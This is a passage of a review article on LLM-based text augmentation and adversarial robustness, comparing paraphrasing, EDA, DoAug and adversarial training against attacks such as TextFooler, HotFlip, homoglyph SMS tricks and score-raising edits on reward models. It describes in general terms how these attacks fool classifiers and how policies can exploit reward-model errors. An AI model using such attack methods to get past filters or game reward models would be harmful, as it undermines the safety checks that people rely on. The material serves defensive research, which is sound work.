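An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined these lists in 14 models. A few good candidates had most of the probability, and many other good ones were far down the list among candidates that would spoil the text. In one collection of stories by GPT-4, 59% began with "Once upon a time". GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

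The researchers define diversity as

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid outputs and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities among them. The numerator is roughly the number of outputs the model really uses. Suppose that a sentence has four good rewrites, and an LLM gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Then $e^H$ is about 1.2 and diversity is 0.30. A developer who sent the same prompt 100 times would get the same rewrite about 97 times.

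A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but gives much of the probability to bad candidates. Restricting the LLM to its top candidates removes many good ones, and these losses multiply over a sentence. If a cutoff kept 90% of the good options at each of 20 choices, only 12% of the good sentences would still be possible. Larger models did slightly better in the tests but had the same problem.

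Training is one cause of low diversity in LLM-written text. According to *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), the people who rate LLM answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards stereotyped writing. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives another cause, which is that an LLM has no memory of earlier batches and so returns to the same likely outputs in each one.

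A simple remedy is to ask for several rewrites in one prompt, so that each can differ from those before it. In *Multi-Sample Prompting*, this consistently increased diversity and made the data more useful for training classifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a refinement called verbalized sampling, in which the LLM lists several answers with a probability for each and a program draws from the list. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better overall than simply asking for all the answers at once.

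Developers can also combine several LLMs. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, models trained on text from several LLMs kept a more varied vocabulary than models trained on text from one. Rewriting real texts helps too, since they supply variety that the LLM might not produce unprompted. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), an LLM rewrote real online messages to remove toxic content, and the results were slightly more varied than the originals. Conversations that an LLM wrote from scratch formed dense clusters of similar texts.

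### Taboo words and hints

Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tested three techniques that researchers already used to get varied paraphrases from crowd workers. An LLM first paraphrased each seed text five times. For the second round, the researchers changed the request in one of three ways:

- **Taboo words:** the prompt forbade the three words most typical of the label in the first round.
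- **Hints:** the prompt included the most unusual earlier paraphrases of the same seed text as examples.
- **Chaining:** the most unusual earlier paraphrases became the new seed texts.

The researchers used five LLMs and six datasets, for 30 combinations, and trained BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as classifiers. Taboo words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations, by about 2% to 10%. The researchers call these increases statistically insignificant, but they repeated each combination only five times. If they tested each combination separately, that was too few repeats for the usual two-sided form of their test to reach significance. An increase in all 30 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

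Hints increased variety only occasionally but produced better classifiers. With Mistral, they raised average accuracy over plain paraphrasing in 25 of the 30 combinations, significantly in 14. Taboo words, which increased the range of words most, raised accuracy significantly in nine and lowered it in two. With BERT, gains were smaller and rarely significant. Unusual earlier paraphrases worked better as hints than random ones, and adding taboo words to hints removed most of the benefit.

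### An LLM trained to paraphrase more freely

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained variety into the LLM instead of requesting it in a prompt. Their method, DoAug, works as follows:

1. A small Llama model with about a billion parameters learns to paraphrase from examples written by ChatGPT.
2. For each of a second set of sentences, a program takes five paraphrases and finds the ones whose embeddings are furthest from the original and closest to it. Further training teaches the model to prefer the furthest.
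3. The program trains a classifier on the developer's data and uses the results to rank the texts by importance. It drops the least important, keeps the middle group unchanged, and sends the most important to the paraphraser.
4. The paraphraser writes several versions of each, and the program keeps those furthest from the original.

The second step uses direct preference optimization, which reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

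$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $y_w$ is the furthest paraphrase and $y_l$ is the closest. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now assigns to a paraphrase, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this step. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the model makes the furthest paraphrase more likely relative to the closest.

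The paraphrase furthest from the original may be the one that changed its meaning. Another LLM, DeepSeek-V3, classified 97% of DoAug's paraphrases as valid, but the researchers report no human check.

They tested DoAug on 12 datasets, using 1,200 texts from each and a BERT classifier trained ten times. The table shows accuracy gains over training on the original texts. The last column gives each method's average rank on five diversity measures, where 1 is the most diverse of the 13 sets.

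| Training data | Average gain in accuracy | Average distance between texts | Vocabulary | Average diversity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | – | 8.95 | 4,737 | 9.8 |
| DoAug | 10.52% | 9.53 | 5,321 | 3.0 |
| Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) | 6.68% | 9.19 | 4,416 | 7.6 |
| Masked words refilled by BERT | 6.59% | 9.00 | 4,158 | 9.8 |
| Back-translation | 6.26% | 9.28 | 4,782 | 6.8 |
| LLM paraphrases with chaining | 5.77% | 9.19 | 4,974 | 4.2 |
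| Plain ChatGPT paraphrases | 5.64% | 9.15 | 4,585 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.40% | 8.94 | 5,939 | 8.0 |

DoAug ranked first for both diversity and accuracy. It raised average accuracy by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for EDA's random edits. Among the other methods, diversity was a poor predictor of accuracy. Chaining ranked second for diversity but ninth of twelve for accuracy, while BERT's replacements were among the least diverse but ranked fourth for accuracy. Plain ChatGPT paraphrases did worse than EDA.

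Part of DoAug's lead comes from choosing which texts to keep and paraphrase, a step the rival methods lack. Wang and colleagues repeated some tests with two other classifiers, GPT-2 and T5, on three datasets. When they paraphrased a random subset of texts, DoAug beat EDA in only three of the six tests. On sentences from medical abstracts, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.5% when they selected texts but added no paraphrases, and the full method reached only 79.8%. Paraphrases contributed much more on the inference dataset MNLI. In the six tests, removing both steps that favour distant paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 points, so variety seems to help, but by less than DoAug's overall lead suggests.

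### More text or more training?

Extra copies also give a classifier more training, even if they contain nothing new. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, argue that this explains most of the reported benefit of older augmentation methods. They trained BERT on 10 or 20 texts and kept training until it had gone 50 passes through the data without improving, much longer than in most earlier studies. They then added ten extra texts for every original.

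The table gives average scores over five datasets. The score is accuracy for tasks with two labels and macro-F1 for the others. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Extra training texts | 10 originals | 20 originals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 |
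| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New texts by GPT-3.5, prompted with three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real texts from the same dataset | 66.1 | 70.7 |

With enough training, neither random edits nor LLM paraphrases helped much. Texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from a description and three examples did help, though less than real texts did. This suggests an LLM is most useful when it adds content that the seed texts lack.

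Insufficient training may also have inflated the gains in the DoAug study. On a dataset of medical symptoms, BERT's accuracy without augmentation averaged 74.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between runs, so some runs probably went badly. Adding texts with simulated scanning errors raised the average to 86.1%, a gain that is hard to attribute to better language in the added texts.

Radliński and colleagues' results are also evidence that copies matter. They took a collection of Reddit comments, added examples of its five rarest emotions, and trained two classifiers, DistilBERT and LaBSE. The table shows the average F1 for those emotions.

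| Extra examples of rare emotions | DistilBERT | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.211 |
| Exact copies, five times | 0.307 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, written one at a time | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Back-translation by GPT-4-turbo | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| Back-translation by DeepL | 0.387 | 0.377 |

GPT-4's paraphrases did no better than exact copies. DeepL, an ordinary translation service, did best with DistilBERT, and one set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases slightly beat it with LaBSE (0.388). DeepL's versions were less varied and closer in meaning to the originals than the LLM paraphrases. The researchers don't report how much the scores varied between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

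GPT-4-turbo's translations helped about as much as copies, even though they seemed to have lost the original meaning. Radliński and colleagues don't explain this. Unrelated text may not have harmed the classifiers, or the similarity calculation may have compared the translations with the wrong originals.

### When LLM paraphrases are worth the cost

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) ran the largest of these comparisons in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*. They made three kinds of change (paraphrasing, inserting words and swapping words), each with an older method and with LLMs (GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). The older paraphrases came from back-translation. For the older insertions, a program put gaps at random places in a text and BERT filled them. The older word swaps worked similarly.

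The researchers varied the number of seed texts per label from 5 to 100 and the number of new versions per seed from 1 to 15. They used six datasets covering news topics, sentiment and what users want from a voice assistant or flight service. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers both in full and with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the original parameters and training only a small set of new ones. In all, they trained 267,300 classifiers.

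In a hand check of a random tenth of the new texts, every LLM paraphrase was valid, compared with 95% to 97% of the texts with inserted or swapped words, whether BERT or an LLM had made the change. The LLM was prompted only to paraphrase, never to cause a wrong answer, which probably explains why its paraphrases kept their original labels much more often than the output of many LLM attacks. Back-translation was 98% to 99% valid, but about 80% of its output was duplicates, so fifteen attempts would produce about three different versions.

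Paraphrasing was most often the best LLM method, and contextual insertion was the best older one. The table shows how often each gave significantly higher accuracy than the other. The study seems to count every tie twice, because its totals match the experimental design only if the ties are halved. The percentages here therefore use half the reported number of ties.

| Classifiers and training | LLM paraphrases better | No significant difference | Contextual insertion better |
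|---|---|---|---|
| All three, full training | 35% | 58% | 6% |
| All three, QLoRA | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| RoBERTa, full training | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| RoBERTa, QLoRA | 21% | 47% | 32% |

The LLM outperformed insertion mainly in experiments with 5 to 20 seed texts per label. When paraphrasing helped in these experiments, it raised accuracy by 2% to 11% over insertion with full training. With 30 or more seeds, the gain fell to between 0.5% and 4%, and insertion was the better method more often. RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier in about 80% of cases, benefited least from the LLM.

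This partly conflicts with Piedboeuf and Langlais, who used even fewer texts and found almost no benefit from paraphrases. The two teams trained their classifiers differently. Cegin and colleagues compared paraphrases with insertion, while Piedboeuf and Langlais also compared classifiers trained on paraphrases with carefully trained classifiers that had no extra data.

The next table gives the estimated cost of making 15 new versions of each seed text, with 100 seeds per label.

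| Method | Time | Money | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, any of the three changes | 70 minutes | about $5 | 0.13 kg |
| Back-translation | 47 minutes | about $3 | 0.09 kg |
| Contextual insertion | 40 minutes | about $0.30 | 0.047 kg |

The LLM cost about 16 times as much as insertion, but the difference was less than $5. For a single small dataset, any gain in accuracy would easily justify that. The difference matters more to a developer who generates millions of texts or regenerates them during training. These are 2024 estimates for two models that are now old, so the ratio may have changed.

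Plain paraphrases are also much cheaper than LLM attacks. Paraphrasing at least 1,500 texts cost $5, or at most a third of a cent per text, compared with about 7 cents per text for Dynamic Deceptor on GPT-4o.

### A 2026 comparison on uneven data

Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, tested eleven methods on seven datasets, some with very few examples of certain labels. The strongest alternative to the LLMs was EmbSMOTE, which duplicates existing training texts. It picks a point between the embeddings of two texts with the same label and adds a copy of the training text nearest to that point.

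The choice of method made almost no difference on the three datasets with nearly equal numbers of each label. On the most uneven of the seven datasets, which has 28 emotion labels, a DistilBERT classifier's macro-F1 was 0.182 without extra data, 0.237 with LLM paraphrases, 0.277 with EDA and 0.292 with EmbSMOTE. Across all seven, the six established LLM methods beat EmbSMOTE significantly twice, tied 16 times and lost 24 times.

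Only about 60% of EmbSMOTE's texts were unique, yet it was usually among the best methods. The share of unique texts correlated only weakly with macro-F1 (an average of −0.17 within datasets), though sets with a higher type-token ratio tended to do better (0.51). Inoshita suggests that LLMs sometimes wrote texts that didn't fit their labels. LLM output also differed from the real texts in length.

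The most elaborate LLM method, CIEGAD, writes new texts aimed at particular groups of examples within each label, and an LLM judge removes the poor texts. The table shows macro-F1 on a 13-label version of the emotion data.

| Original training texts | EmbSMOTE | LLM paraphrases | CIEGAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.134 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.262 | 0.380 |
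| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.560 | 0.521 |

CIEGAD led slightly with 1,000 texts or fewer, but by less than the variation between runs. Paraphrases did worse than EmbSMOTE at every size. Even 500 texts average about 38 per emotion, more than the 5 to 20 at which Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky found paraphrases most useful, although the rare emotions had fewer.

One run of CIEGAD took about an hour on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor, while training the classifier took 13 seconds. Both LLMs in the study had only 8 billion parameters. The newer one, Qwen3, raised CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, close to EmbSMOTE's. Inoshita didn't test any of the much stronger LLMs of late 2026, which might do better still.

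### Mixing random edits with generated text

Researchers can also combine rules with language models. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 social media posts and aimed to add 30,000 more. They used EDA, one of four small language models (0.8 to 1.3 billion parameters), or an equal mix of the two. They trained some models on the posts first and gave others only three examples in a prompt. In half the set-ups, the prompt also named the group that the post should be about, such as a religion or age group.

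The researchers then kept only the generated texts to which a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts assigned the intended label. This filter removes many mislabelled texts, but also the correctly labelled ones that would have fixed the classifier's mistakes.

| Training data | F1 for hate speech | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.652 | 0.773 |
| Repeated copies | 0.653 | 0.773 |
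| EDA | 0.714 | 0.799 |
| Prompted T5, the best model on its own | 0.700 | 0.798 |
| EDA mixed with T5 trained on the posts | 0.722 | 0.805 |

Adding copies didn't help here, so EDA's benefit can't come only from longer training. EDA did at least as well as any of the models alone and used a tiny fraction of the processor time. Generating text for all the experiments took about 500 hours of processor time. The best mixture was slightly better than EDA, perhaps because random edits and newly written posts provide different information.

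The study also bears on whether training texts need to look natural. Two annotators judged whether samples of the generated posts could plausibly have come from a person. Three set-ups each supplied 15,000 hateful posts after filtering, and their prompts didn't name a target group:

| Model | Realistic posts | F1 for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, prompted with examples | 70% | 0.700 |
| T5, prompted with examples | 0% | 0.700 |
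| OPT, trained on the posts | 0% | 0.652 |

T5's output was so nonsensical that the annotators couldn't label it, yet it helped as much as OPT's mostly realistic posts. OPT's nonsense didn't help at all. Realism therefore didn't determine how useful these texts were, and the experiment doesn't show why some helped and others didn't.

Casula and Tonelli also tried their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short test messages that people built from templates such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group. Training with EDA alone gave F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.64 across the seven groups. The mixture that had done best on ordinary posts scored 0.30 to 0.47 and did worse than EDA for every group. A mixture with OPT in place of T5 beat EDA for all seven.

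## Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack

A developer can't control which attacks a model will face after training. Training on A2T's word swaps greatly reduced A2T's own success but barely reduced TextFooler's success on short reviews. Training on Sinha and colleagues' imitations of one round of human attacks helped on later rounds of inference examples, but hardly at all on later rounds of hate speech.

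Other studies suggest that protection carries over to attacks that make similar edits but weakens against other kinds of edits. They give little support to the idea that protection carries over better when the training examples are natural. In the broadest comparison, training on LLM paraphrases gave less protection than training on garbled text, although the paraphrases had not been selected for causing errors.

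### Training on typos to resist synonym swaps

Some of the researchers behind the survey of 378 readers had earlier tested whether easy-to-generate, unrealistic examples can protect a model against realistic attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) counted the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS as realistic, and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos such as "pKorly" for "poorly", as unrealistic. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

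Each DistilBERT classifier was trained for one epoch on ordinary text and then for four epochs on examples from one of the attacks. The number of examples was the same for every attack. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and test attack | Ordinary training | Trained on typos | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
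| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on typos always improved robustness, but only by 12% to 56% as much as training on TextFooler's examples. Typo examples were faster to make, since a TextFooler example took almost five times as long, but using more of them did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the typo training to 20 epochs, and the classifiers never became as robust as those trained on TextFooler's examples.

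To find out why, the researchers compared the classifier's internal representations of the two kinds of example. Typos and synonym swaps moved a text's representation in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. But TextFooler's examples were spread more widely along the boundary between the two labels, while the typo examples were bunched together and so covered only some of the places where the classifier was weak.

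The same study included two tasks without text. One was detecting traffic from networks of hijacked computers, where training on physically impossible traffic data protected the model completely against a realistic attack. The other was detecting malicious software, where unrealistic examples gave almost no protection and moved the data in a very different direction from the real attack (a similarity of 0.39). Realism therefore mattered less than whether the training examples resembled the later attack in the features the model used.

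That also limits what the text results show. TextFooler was one of the two test attacks, and the other, PWWS, also swaps synonyms, so a classifier trained on TextFooler's examples was tested only on the kind of edit it had learned from. The researchers didn't run the reverse test, in which a classifier trained on synonym swaps faces typos. "Realistic" is also too strong a word, since readers in the later survey suspected most of the texts from both attacks.

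The gains are larger than those of Morris and colleagues, who found no reliable benefit from retraining on TextFooler's examples. One possible reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues made new examples in every epoch, while Morris and colleagues made theirs once.

### Five attacks on three kinds of scoring model

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested many more combinations of training and attack. Their models give each text a score instead of a label:

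- A retriever turns a search query and a collection of passages into vectors, and scores each passage by how close it is to the query.
- A reranker reads the query together with each retrieved passage and puts the passages in a better order.
- A reward model scores an LLM's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train LLMs to write responses that people prefer.

Scores make it easy to define a failure without deciding what counts as harmful. Editing an irrelevant passage shouldn't move it to the top of the search results, and editing a response that people rejected shouldn't make it outscore the one they chose.

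Three of the attacks search for damaging edits. The first makes simple string edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words. The second, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to pick replacements. The third takes replacements from ModernBERT, a masked language model. Each search tries 256 edited versions per step and keeps the best, for up to 512 steps.

The other two attacks insert text. One adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The other copies the search query into an irrelevant passage, so it applies only to retrievers and rerankers.

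With such a long search, most attacks on most models succeed eventually, so the researchers also report the average number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512. This average rises when successful attacks take longer or when more attacks fail. Against an ordinary reward model, string edits succeeded 93.3% of the time with an average of 98 steps, which works out at about 68 steps per successful attack. After training on string edits, success fell to 67.0% and the average rose to 256, which works out at about 130 steps per successful attack, almost twice as many as before.

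The table gives the success rates against reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, with the average number of steps in brackets. PGD (projected gradient descent) shifts the vectors that represent the words without changing the words themselves.

| Training | String edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
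| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| LLM paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on either string edits or HotFlip's swaps protected against both kinds of attack. Training on LLM paraphrases gave much less protection. The attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.7%, a difference of two attacks out of 300, though the successful attacks needed more steps than before.

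Training on paraphrases did no better for the other two kinds of model, rerankers and retrievers. String edits succeeded against rerankers slightly more often after paraphrase training (95.9%) than before it (94.2%), and their success rate against retrievers stayed at 99.7%. Tamber and colleagues also trained each model at several strengths and correlated training strength with robustness. A correlation of 1 means that stronger training always went with more robustness, and 0 means no relationship. For reward models attacked with string edits, the correlation was 0.92 for training on string edits and 0.14 for training on paraphrases. For rerankers, the correlation for paraphrases was −0.18, so stronger paraphrase training tended to make them easier to fool.

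The masked-model swaps are the best test of whether robustness carries over to natural-looking attacks, because they produce the most readable text of the three searches and no model had trained on them. Even against these swaps, training on garbled text gave better protection than training on natural paraphrases. Against rerankers, the attack took an average of 88 steps after ordinary training, 88 after paraphrase training, 111 after HotFlip training and 115 after training on string edits. The order was similar for reward models, and for retrievers all the differences were small.

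High success rates for this attack are partly misleading because the swaps can change the text's meaning. In one example, the rejected response explained how to build a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 swaps, it told the reader to make the program nearly useless and said that generating racist content was illegal. The edited text may have deserved a higher score than the original.

Protection against edits didn't reliably carry over to insertions. Training rerankers on string edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training them on insertions cut that rate to 0.2% but raised HotFlip's success rate from 97.9% to 100%. For reward models, however, training on insertions also gave some protection against edits.

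The best overall defence combined string edits, HotFlip, PGD and insertions. It left out paraphrases because they had helped little. Training on one type of attack sometimes protected better against that type, as HotFlip training did for rerankers, but the combination protected against a wider range of attacks. It also slightly improved search quality for retrievers and rerankers, while reward models' average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

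Tamber and colleagues then used the combined reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This also tests transfer, because an LLM in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes by writing new responses rather than damaging existing ones. Another LLM judged the resulting model against one trained with an ordinary reward model, favoring the first in 46.3% of comparisons and the second in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original Llama model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. So training on mostly unnatural edits also helped a little against responses written by an LLM. The researchers didn't run this test with a reward model trained on paraphrases.

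### Natural variety and selection for failure

The paraphrases differed from the other training texts in more than naturalness, so these results don't show that natural examples make poor training data. An LLM paraphrased each passage or response without any information about the model's mistakes, and every paraphrase was used in training whether or not it caused an error. The table lists naturalness and the use of the model's mistakes separately.

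| Text | Not selected for causing errors | Selected for causing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural | Random typos | HotFlip's swaps |
| Natural | Ordinary LLM paraphrases | LLM rewrites that fool the target classifier |

Tamber and colleagues tested natural variety (the bottom left cell), but the case for LLM-written adversarial examples depends on the bottom right cell. How the examples are selected can matter a great deal. In the HotFlip study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, training on character changes chosen to cause errors gave far more protection than training on random changes.

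The training losses in Tamber and colleagues' study also favoured the edits. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $s(x')$ the score of its changed version, the two losses are:

$$L_{\text{edit}}=\max\bigl(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\bigr)^2 \qquad L_{\text{paraphrase}}=\bigl(s(x')-s(x)\bigr)^2$$

The first loss is zero unless the edit raises the score, so training concentrates on changes that would help an attacker. The second penalizes a paraphrase as much for lowering the score as for raising it, although none of the attacks is meant to lower a score. It is also suitable only if the two versions deserve the same score, but an LLM's paraphrase may be clearer than the original, and a good reward model should then score it higher.

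A fair test would select the paraphrases that raised the score and use the first loss for both kinds of text. People would also need to check that the selected paraphrases had kept their meaning.

### When paraphrase training does help

The earlier *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about paraphrases. It changed the prompts and responses in an existing test for reward models in 28 ways. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text or writing "# bad" after every line of a correct computer program. It measured how often a model still scored the better of two responses higher.

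They trained a reward model to give each response and its LLM paraphrase similar scores, using the same kind of squared difference as Tamber and colleagues. The table compares it with an ordinary reward model, whose figure comes first in each cell.

| Part of the test | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on changed inputs | Drop, all changes | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
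| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that training on paraphrases also helped with changes that look nothing like paraphrases, and that it roughly halved the drop in accuracy when hard chat questions were changed. But a model can also reduce this drop by doing worse on the originals. On hard chat, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the originals and rose by 3.6 on the changed inputs, so a little over half of the apparent improvement came from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety questions, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both. In the other three parts, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate on changed inputs.

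On hard chat and reasoning, the last column surprisingly shows that paraphrase training made the model more robust to other changes but made little or no difference to its robustness to paraphrases. Perhaps the extra loss made the model less sensitive to small differences in general, instead of teaching it what a paraphrase is.

How the developer uses the paraphrases also matters. Wu and colleagues tried simply adding them to the training data with the original scores, which resembles plain augmentation. The drop on chat questions was then 12.2 points, about midway between the drops with ordinary training and with the squared-difference method.

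The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues made their changes in advance, without searching for the ones that fooled each model, and they expected targeted changes to do more damage. Tamber and colleagues' search could try up to 256 versions at each of 512 steps. A model that tolerates most changes can still fail on a few, and a search only has to find one of those. The studies also used different models and training data, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference.

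Wu and colleagues included one mild form of search. They had an LLM write 64 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best, which favors responses whose quality the reward model overestimates. They also trained the LLM on responses chosen this way. Another LLM judged the results and preferred those from the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of cases. Training on paraphrases may therefore help when the texts that exploit a model's mistakes are ordinary LLM prose, even if it doesn't stop someone who edits the text word by word. The judge was the same LLM that had written the training paraphrases, so a test with a different judge would be more convincing.

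### Changes that readers can't see

A text can look completely natural to a person and still differ greatly from the texts a classifier was trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied two attacks on text-message filters that exploit this. One inserts invisible characters, and the other replaces letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The researchers sent messages altered in these ways between real phones and confirmed that they arrived intact.

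They also trained spam classifiers on some attacks and held others back for testing. Robustness transferred almost completely to held-out attacks of the same kind, but much less to attacks that used lookalike letters. The adversarial training examples came from messages in the test set, so any overlap with the messages used for testing would have inflated the results.

Human raters would judge the lookalike message the most natural of all because they would see no change, but it contains characters that rarely occur inside English words. Training on fluent rewrites wouldn't prepare a classifier for these characters, because the rewrites use ordinary letters. Converting lookalikes to ordinary letters before classification would be a more direct remedy.

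Salman and colleagues instead recommend combining classifiers that split text into words and word parts differently, because an attack that evades one may not evade another. Their most robust arrangement marks a message as spam if any of the classifiers does, but it blocks more legitimate messages.

### Replacing human text with LLM text

Some developers use LLM-written text instead of human-written text for ordinary training, which may also affect robustness. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024), in *Large Language Models as Robust Data Generators in Software Analytics*, compared the two on three software-related tasks. One task was to separate civil from uncivil comments that programmers make on each other's work. Each classifier used one of two sets of 4,485 comments, one written by people and the other by ChatGPT, each split between training and testing.

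Before any attack, the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's comments were slightly more accurate (96%, against 94% to 95%). The next table gives attack success rates across BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The TextBugger attack combines typos with word swaps.

| Attack | Trained on human comments | Trained on ChatGPT comments |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 38–39% | 77–81% |
| BERT-Attack | 47–49% | 50–57% |
| TextFooler | 66–70% | 68–73% |
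| PWWS | 56–61% | 55–62% |
| TextBugger | 38–43% | 36–42% |

Models trained on human text were more robust in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and attack. They were also more robust in all 12 combinations for detecting programs that do the same thing, and in 9 of 12 for summarising code. Good accuracy on ordinary LLM-written text therefore didn't guarantee robustness.

The cause is less clear, because each classifier seems to have been tested against attacks on texts from the same source as its training data. The ChatGPT-trained classifiers would then have been tested on ChatGPT's comments, which may be easier to attack. Awal and colleagues removed human comments longer than the longest one from ChatGPT, but this doesn't make the average lengths equal. Separating the effect of the training data from that of the test texts would require testing both classifiers against attacks on the same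 comments.

The gap also varies by attack, from very large for BAE to small or absent for TextBugger and PWWS. None of the ChatGPT comments was an adversarial example, so the study is better evidence about replacing human data than about adding LLM rewrites to it.

### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same classifier on equal numbers of rule-based, search-based and LLM-written adversarial examples and then attacked it with methods it hadn't seen. VAULT selected LLM-written examples because they caused errors, but it measured the results on fixed test sets and didn't attack the retrained classifier.

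The study closest in design tested sentiment classifiers for Bangla. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five models on paraphrases, back-translations or examples from all their attacks combined, then attacked the models in five ways. A small model built for paraphrasing wrote the paraphrases, not an instruction-following LLM. The table shows how often four of the attacks still succeeded, averaged over the five models and four datasets. It leaves out the fifth, the study's own word-swap attack, which almost never worked.

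| Test attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The mixture did best against every attack in the table, as it mostly did for Tamber and colleagues. Paraphrase training did worst, even against paraphrases. But the differences are small and come from a single training run per setting. Ahmed and colleagues also hadn't yet attacked the models without adversarial training, so we can't tell from their figures how much any of the three methods helped. They relied only on automatic similarity scores to check whether meaning was preserved, and at least one of their successful paraphrases had changed what the sentence said.

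## Training against attackers who also use language models

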